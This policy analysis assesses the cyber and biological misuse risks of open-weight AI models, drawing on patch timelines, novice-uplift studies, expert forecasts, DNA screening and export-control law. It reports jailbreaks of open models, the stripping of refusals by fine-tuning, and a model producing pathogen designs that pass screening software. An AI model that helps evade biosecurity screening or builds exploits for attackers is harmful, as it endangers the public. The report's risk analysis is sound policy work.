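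| Lag | Open-weight equal arrives | Latest report date, two-week fix | Latest report date, 90-day fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 25 March 2026, before the launch |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| 12 months | 7 April 2027 | 7 February 2027 | 23 November 2026 |

With a four-month lag, defenders had about two months to find and report flaws that could be fixed quickly, and no time for flaws that were slow to fix. Three more months of lag would have more than doubled their time for the quick fixes and given them eleven weeks for the slow ones. A modest delay in open-weight releases can therefore help defenders a lot if they use the time. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source backlog have already missed the deadlines that a four-month lag would set.

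The assumption about users is optimistic. Large cloud services can update their servers within hours, and browsers mostly update themselves, but hospitals and factories may wait months before they can switch off a machine to update it. Some equipment never gets a fix because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, as often happens with old routers, cameras and industrial controllers. Mosk could see when vendors issued fixes but not whether anyone installed them, so even his encouraging results provide little evidence about how quickly users install fixes.

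Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's developers have fixed the flaw. But each manufacturer that built the library into a product also has to make an update, and the product's owner has to install it, so a lag of a few months does not protect devices that never get the update.

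Fixes can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. Mosk cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once the flaw is public. Open-weight models also seem to have caught up fastest at writing exploits for known flaws. Glasswing's success may therefore put people who update late at greater risk, even if everyone else is safer.

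### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Early access reaches only the organisations a developer selects. Anthropic extended Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations in June, but millions of businesses, schools and local governments will never be included, and firms in China and Russia cannot join. All of them can use an open-weight model, which is also cheap enough for routine use. Vals estimated that one simulated attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks this gives defenders a strong reason to test their own networks with open models.

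Safeguards on closed models can also block defenders while they are responding to an attack, as happened when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in. It used an open-weight model instead, which The Indian Express identified as GLM-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI offer verified access, which removes some of these blocks for approved professionals. This helps companies that applied beforehand, but a small organisation may not learn that it needs approval until after a break-in.

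Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The usual reason for doubt in cybersecurity is that a defender has to protect every system, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. A company that has updated 99% of its 2,000 computers still has 20 that an attacker could use. A cheap model makes it practical to look for those 20, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to release a patch, for testing or for scheduled downtime.

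This reply is strong for the first step of an attack and weaker for the rest. After getting in, an intruder usually has to take many more steps to reach anything valuable, and defenders can notice any of them. "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching, so models' progress on it does not show how they would fare against a competent security team. A small company without such a team has much less protection once an intruder gets in.

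Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers depends on who the defender is. A company with engineers who can fix the flaws a model finds probably gains, because it can search its own code more thoroughly than an outsider can. An organisation that relies on old equipment and other people's software gains little from a list of flaws it cannot fix. In the long run, the balance should shift towards defenders, because developers can use the same models to remove flaws before they ship new software. Anthropic expects this too, but warns that the years before then carry new risks because people find flaws faster than they fix them. The best open-weight models are arriving during that period.

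### How much damage has there been?

There appears to be no published estimate of the total damage from attacks that used open-weight models, only individual reports. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes attacks on Asian organisations, and Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike linked DeepSeek's model to attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The number of countries indicates the attacks' reach, but not how much money or data the victims lost or whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model.

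Other reports suggest the effect has been limited so far. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, but that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen in real attacks weren't very good. K-News reports that Wired found criminals often choose older models, open and closed, because they're cheaper and easier to use. A model's best test score may therefore predict crime poorly for some time after its release.

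Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws stayed level is the closest thing to an overall measure, but it has large gaps. It covers only particular firms' products, and it counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against 10,000 victims counts the same as one used once. It also covers very little of the period since late August, when GLM-5.3 became available to download. If open-weight models are starting to cause more serious damage, it would probably show up first in data for the end of 2026 and 2027, among organisations that are slow to update.

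## How large is the biological risk?

The lag helps defenders against hacking because it gives them time to repair the flaws an attacker would need. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease) stays useful much longer. The closest equivalent to a software fix is a vaccine or a drug, which researchers have to develop and test, factories have to produce, and governments have to distribute. A lag of four to seven months, as AISI measured for cyber, would cover a small part of that work. A vaccine or drug also usually protects against only one disease, and defenders may not know which disease to prepare for.

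Other differences make a biological attack less likely than a cyberattack. A hacker can try an exploit thousands of times and often learns within seconds whether it worked. Laboratory work takes weeks, uses up materials and can fail without any clear reason. Most criminals want money, and an epidemic could infect the attacker's own family. Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, that biological attacks have been very rare. There are too few past cases to estimate the risk from, so the estimates rely on tests of models, trials with people and expert forecasts.

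### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. This was a precaution, as Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold, and it could no longer show this. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution.

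Anthropic's current policy describes the dangerous capabilities separately from the protections, as CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological).

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Novices | Create known biological threats |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
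| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team | Develop and use new weapons without the rare specialists this now requires |

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models it already treated that way. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology, Opus 5 scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, with no trials involving people. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later mid-range model, as having CB-1 capabilities.

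Anthropic judges that none of these models has crossed CB-2. In June 2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the case of Mythos 5. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards, which a thief might obtain, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text focuses on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists through the whole process. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but the new condition looks harder to meet, so a finding that a model has not met it may be less reassuring than the same finding under the old text.

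### Have open-weight models reached the 2025 levels?

Open-weight models have probably passed Claude Opus 4 on test scores. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 came out eleven months after Claude Opus 4, so GLM-5.2 should be well ahead of Opus 4. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which also suggests that it has passed Opus 4. But that comparison covers general ability, and CAISI's biology questions tested only the model's safeguards.

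Evidence on other open-weight models is thinner. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that gpt-oss stayed below High even after fine-tuning for biology, but stronger open-weight models have come out since. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only cyber. There appears to be no published study in which evaluators removed the refusals from one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, trained it further in biology and measured how much it helped novices. Without such a study, nobody can say with confidence that these models meet the definition of High or CB-1.

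Matching Claude Opus 4 would also not prove that an open-weight model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI applied their 2025 protections because they could not rule out danger, so a match would mean only that the open-weight model might be dangerous too. The closed models, at least, got extra filters and monitoring when they reached that level.

Epoch measured a lag of four to six months for open-weight models in general capability. If the same lag holds here, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 between October and December 2026. Unless data filtering holds them back in biology, open-weight models may soon give well-resourced attackers the kind of help that worried Anthropic in June.

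### What novices managed with a model's help

Test scores show what a model can answer. Two studies from February 2026 measured what people with little experience could do with a model's help, one using computer tasks and the other laboratory work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a computer-based study, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. Its 57 participants, all novices, worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat human experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices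 were not getting the most out of the models.

These participants used hosted models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If attackers had the same experience, an open-weight model of equal ability would have given them little extra help in 2025, though newer filters on hosted models may have changed that.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and goals but no instructions.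 The virus was harmless, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The study's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely. The researchers decided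 on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

A likely reason the results differed from those of the computer study is that the models were worse at some of the practical work than at answering questions. They often recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing somebody do it. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

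The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Its designers had expected 40% of the group with models and 19% of the other group to finish the core tasks. The actual success rate was so low that the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and novices with newer models, or more practice using them, might do better. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would be more useful than another set of benchmark scores.

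Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, which makes their trial especially useful for judging open weights. It came closer to testing a private copy than a hosted service, and it suggests that an unfiltered model with mid-2025 capabilities would have given most novices modest help at best.

### From a capability to a number of deaths

Righetti, also one of the trial's senior authors, tried to work out what such results imply for the risk of an epidemic. He considered one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus. He multiplied the number of people with the necessary skills by the chance that they try, avoid being stopped and start an epidemic, and by the likely number of deaths. He compared the present with a future in which AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

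| Estimate | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Everyone else in the model who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

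The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than those with biology PhDs. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which has little data behind it. His 90% range for the yearly chance with AI coaching runs from 0.15%, which is also his central estimate without coaching, to 13%. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% without coaching and 0.6% with it.

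The second column assumes that nobody adds further protections. That is a fair assumption about a stripped open-weight model itself, though protections elsewhere, such as checks on laboratory supplies, could still help. If a release made this level of coaching widely available half a year early, Righetti's central figures would imply about 6,000 additional expected deaths. Almost all of these come from a rise of roughly 0.4 percentage points in the chance of an epidemic that kills perhaps millions.

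Mid-2025 models probably had not reached this level. Righetti's definition includes a randomised trial in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with models did 1.4 percentage points worse. A rough calculation from their counts gives a 95% range from 10 points worse to 7 points better, which just excludes a 10-point gain. The trial doesn't match the definition exactly, since most of the participants had not yet graduated and the tasks were simpler than a real project.

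### What the experts forecast

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question seems to cover attacks by states and groups, and perhaps accidents, as well as attacks by lone individuals.

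The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

Most participants expected AI to reach this milestone after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' estimate for 2028 is therefore now 1.5%. But people who thought the milestone was at least five years away may have pictured a far more capable system than o3. Hong and colleagues tested models of that generation, including o3, and saw no clear rise in the number of novices who completed the work.

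Experts have also overestimated this kind of effect before. In a survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, experts and forecasters predicted that 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Their prediction for the group without models, 12%, was too high as well.

The institute also asked experts to estimate the yearly risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, which is lower than the figure for a good score on a written test, even though the virus-making scenario should be more dangerous. Medians from separate questions need not be perfectly consistent, but the mismatch is a reason to treat both figures as rough.

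The forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, nearly back to the starting point, when participants assumed two protections were in place. The first was a legal requirement in major economies for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The second was that frontier models had safeguards against jailbreaks and were legally required to be proprietary, with closed weights. Summaries of the second protection often mention only the measures against jailbreaking.

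The 0.4% forecast therefore applies to a world in which nobody can lawfully publish the weights of a frontier model. It does not show that screening and better safeguards on hosted services would lower the risk as far while equally capable open-weight models were available. The institute's summary gives no figure for screening alone. If screening helps at all, the experts' forecast for mandatory screening with open weights would presumably lie between 0.4% and 1.25%. It is also unclear whether the experts counted an open-weight model that is six months behind as a "frontier model".

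### Does biology favour the attacker?

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. He thinks testing should settle whether this concern is justified, and he opposes a ban on open-weight models.

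Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. Someone who knows what to do still needs practical skill, suitable materials, a place to work and enough organisation to sustain a long project without attracting attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found it early-stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency.

The laboratory trial supports much of this reply. Hong and colleagues gave both groups an equipped laboratory, a stock of supplies and eight weeks to work with no need for secrecy. About 94% of the participants still did not complete the core tasks. Participants also did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have to arrange everything that the researchers provided.

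But the trial also shows that some practical skills are easier to pick up than experts assume. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it. The need for hands-on skill may therefore be a weaker barrier at some stages than at others, and only the stages where an attacker lacks skill stand in their way. A group that includes a trained biologist faces fewer of these obstacles than a novice, and might gain more from a model because the biologist could recognise bad advice.

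Amodei's point about defence holds even if the sceptics are right that few attackers would succeed, because practical obstacles lower the chance that an attack starts an epidemic but don't speed up a vaccine afterwards. Present evidence favours the sceptics on what untrained people could do with the models of 2025. Their case is weaker for trained teams and for models as capable as Mythos 5, where the public evidence consists mostly of developers' own judgements.

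### Screening orders for DNA

Synthesis screening checks orders for DNA, one of the materials an attacker may need. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and check that the customer is a real institution or person with a plausible reason to want it. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

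The supplier does this screening, so it does not depend on anything inside an AI model. Someone who has removed every safeguard from a downloaded model faces the same questions as someone who used a textbook. Screening is one of the few protections that remain after a model's weights are released.

Screening does not cover all synthetic DNA. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a voluntary system misses companies that don't take part and leaves those that do with costs their competitors avoid. The legal requirement in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario would fix this in the major economies, but not elsewhere. To be complete, rules would also have to cover the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

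Customer checks work best against outsiders. Scientists at a recognised institute usually have a good reason to order sensitive material, and a supplier cannot easily tell which of them might misuse it. Anthropic found researchers with links to states of concern using Claude, and they would probably look like ordinary customers to a supplier. Screening also compares orders with known organisms, which works less well for something new, so it is a better defence against the known threats covered by CB-1 than against the novel ones covered by CB-2.

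AI could also weaken screening. The coaching that raises Righetti's estimate includes help with evading it. In Anthropic's tests of this ability, Opus 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for concern is all ten. Anthropic is not confident that differences between models on this test would carry over to real orders. Still, the result suggests that screening software designed before such models existed needs regular testing against them.

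If evaluators find that an open-weight model can get a dangerous order past the software, suppliers can improve the software. They can then use the new version to check every later order, including orders from people who downloaded the model months earlier.

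## What can be done about weights that cannot be recalled?

Most proposals for limiting misuse act earlier than synthesis screening does. They would slow developers down, require tests before release, protect closed weights from theft, or limit who can distribute and run models. All of these are harder to do effectively, though to different degrees, because strong open-weight models come from China, France and the United States, and a release in one country reaches people in all the others.

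A government can act quickly against a hosted model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreigner, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. No order could have switched off Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, and chips are the most obvious one.

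### Slowing developers down

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips elsewhere. For example, Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). A rule of 16 November 2026 puts much more scrutiny on chip sales to such data centres (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

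Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, at one site or across linked sites. Data centres must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

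That is enough to fine-tune a model or run one for customers, but it is not much for training a new one. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5.

The rule should make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up, but its effect on misuse is indirect. It restricts companies by location, regardless of what their models can do, so it does nothing about a dangerous release from France or the United States. Developers can also use better methods to make up for a shortage of chips. Just Security concludes that export controls may delay developers, but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open-weight releases. Critics also object that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow,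 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

Closed developers can make distillation harder without waiting for a law. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic has stopped users from altering conversation history, a way to extract Claude's reasoning. But a developer needs only one strong model to distill from, so all the leading laboratories would have to protect theirs about equally well. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and American laboratories are now restricting chips and distillation. Any effect should show up in the models of 2027.

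### Testing before release

A developer that finds a dangerous capability before publishing a model can still keep the weights private. Its tests would need to include fine-tuning the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer or a regulator would also have to decide in advance how capable a model can be before its weights must stay private. Just Security has argued for choosing how to release each model according to its risks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise wants rules to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

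Several laws use a cruder measure, the amount of computing used in training. Developers can estimate this before they start, and nobody has to agree on a test. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028 and 10²⁴ in 2030. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the later models, although they would be just as dangerous.

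Developers can also release a model in stages, as Moonshot did when it offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before publishing the weights. During the hosted stage, outsiders can test the model, and the developer can see how people misuse it and still close their accounts. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

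How much time a delay gives defenders depends on what other developers do. Suppose two companies reach the same capability a month apart, and the first waits three months before publishing its weights. Defenders gain only one month if the second company publishes at once, but all three if it also waits three months. A common rule would therefore give defenders more time than a voluntary one, but it would have to cover every country with a leading open-weight developer.

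### What the law requires

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 sets a level of capability above which developers must keep a general-purpose model's weights closed.

| Rule | Models it singles out | What it asks of developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
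| California's SB 53 | Those above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Those the National Security Agency (NSA) selects for their cyber capability | Give agencies up to 30 days' access before release, if the developer agrees | In force, but voluntary |
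| China's draft export rules | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in a global top ten | Obtain a licence before export | Draft, but registration is already compulsory |

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documents that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties as developers of closed models. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because its licence requires some larger businesses to sign a separate agreement.

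ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from Epoch that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. The strictest European duties should therefore apply to some leading Chinese models, while California's law would not apply to any that Chinese developers had released by 20 October. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 falls below both thresholds, though the European Commission can extend the strictest duties to models it considers equally risky.

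The European rules apply to foreign developers that offer a model in the EU. The Commission can fine them and ask them to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. A developer with no European business may ignore the fine. The Commission therefore has the most influence over companies that want to sell in Europe, such as Mistral, Alibaba and the American laboratories.

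SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It requires disclosure but doesn't require a model to meet any particular safety standard. A developer could comply by publishing a framework, following it, and honestly reporting that the model can help attackers. The RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

The US government prefers voluntary testing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, explains that under the order, agencies will set a classified benchmark for cyber capability and the NSA will decide which models qualify as a "covered frontier model". The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance before release. Trump had shelved a nearly identical draft in May after pressure from technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* notes that the final version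 cut the review period from 90 days to 30. According to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026), Google and OpenAI praised the order, and Anthropic said it looked forward to helping carry it out.

It is less clear whether the review covers open weights. The order selects models by cyber capability, and the law firm Steptoe notes that it does not define "covered frontier model", so an open-weight model could in principle qualify. However, The Next Web reported that the resulting framework left out open-source models. The distinction matters mostly for American developers, because Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have little reason to volunteer for a classified review by the NSA. CAISI can still test their models once they are available.

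The US government has been cautious about restricting open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks, work out what evidence would justify restrictions, and stay ready to act. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the largest closed models, but not on open weights. According to The Vanguard USA, the government never enforced that rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally rescinds it.

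The 2024 advice to monitor open-weight models made sense when those models were weak at hacking. It is less convincing now, because monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results before the next release. About seven weeks after CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had strong cyber skills, Z.ai published a stronger model.

### China's draft export rules

China's rules could matter more than American ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would ban exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure or government systems. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture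 of the largest and most capable models.

Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. ChinaTalk counts only three other Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters. A developer could stay under the threshold by making a slightly smaller model, but might still need a licence if the model ranked in the global top ten on any of several measures.

But the draft makes an exception for open release. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that companies publishing restricted AI technology would get automatic licences and could go ahead once they had registered. A company that wanted to install the same model privately on a foreign customer's servers could need an ordinary licence. For preventing misuse, this is backwards, because the customer is one known organisation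 and an open release reaches everyone. It makes more sense if the government mainly wants to protect Chinese technology while keeping the influence that open models bring.

ChinaTalk also thinks companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. Registration is already compulsory. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, so the first companies to register seem to have completed the process within days. Registration still gives the government advance notice of a release, and the government could later add a safety test at that stage.

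The proposed ban on exporting attack tools may already have had an effect. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, after the proposal appeared. They also report that China's main economic planning agency is speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. The timing doesn't prove that the proposal caused the removal. Still, Chinese regulators have ways to influence Chinese developers that US and EU regulators lack.

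The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 led to an argument in Washington over Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Other reports suggested that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Those restrictions would not remove the companies' published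 models from anyone's computer.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, led the industry letter against restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed it although both depend on selling access to closed models, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined. In a passage Willison quotes, the letter appeals to a long tradition of learning from existing technologies and improving them.

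The signatories' strongest argument is that restrictions would certainly hurt lawful users and might barely affect attackers. Defenders could lose tools like the open model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said the company tried several models before switching to an open one, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company could quickly adapt that model to the investigation. Wolf also said that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can help attackers.

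Amodei agrees with much of this. In Anthropic's post of 27 July, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than the United States has, which would be equally dangerous whether or not the government published the weights.

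He instead asks for stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wants testing to settle his disagreement with the letter about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

A capability test can show whether a model can build an exploit, but not whether more defenders than attackers will use that ability or how quickly hospitals will install updates. Testing would settle the dispute over some models, particularly those that turn out to be weak, but would do little to settle it for the strongest ones.

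Much also depends on what happens to a model that fails the test, which Amodei does not specify in his post. If the developer only has to publish the result, the test only requires disclosure. If the developer must fix the problem before release, a closed model could pass by adding filters and monitoring, but an open-weight model could not rely on either. Above some level of capability, the test would then allow closed models and block open ones. That might be the right outcome, but its supporters should defend it as a ban on publishing the most dangerous models.

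Closed developers would gain from such a rule, which is why critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. He also supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help a company whose cheap open-weight model is good enough to compete with Claude.

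The letter's supporters have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret because it signed the letter but, according to The Decoder, continued to lobby against open weights. Both sides' interests are good reasons to have somebody independent design and run the tests, but they aren't evidence of whether open-weight models are dangerous.

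Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Cooperation is plausible on biology, since a pandemic would harm every country, but less plausible on hacking, because governments want their own attack tools and may not want to reveal how good those are.

According to Zhou, as of 15 October the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List or adopted a general ban. It was moving towards narrower measures, such as limits on what government bodies can buy and support for American open-weight models. The November chip rule meets part of Amodei's first request, and the September advisory on distillation partly addresses his second. None of the American measures described here makes testing compulsory.

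### Protecting closed weights

Releases in other countries are less of a problem for rules against theft. Only a few companies have frontier models well ahead of the open ones, and most of these companies are American, so the US government alone could require better protection for most of the weights a thief would want.

Existing legal duties to secure weights are modest. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, under which they protect against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, a standard close to RAND's SL3. The code exempts a model if a more capable one can already be downloaded, since stealing the weaker model would add little risk. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection.

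California's duty to report incidents also has a large gap. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a laboratory that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt might not have to report it under that heading. A duty to report every theft to the government, in confidence if necessary, would be a small burden. It would help answer the questions that Khanna put to the laboratories, and would warn defenders that someone already had a capability they thought they had months to prepare for.

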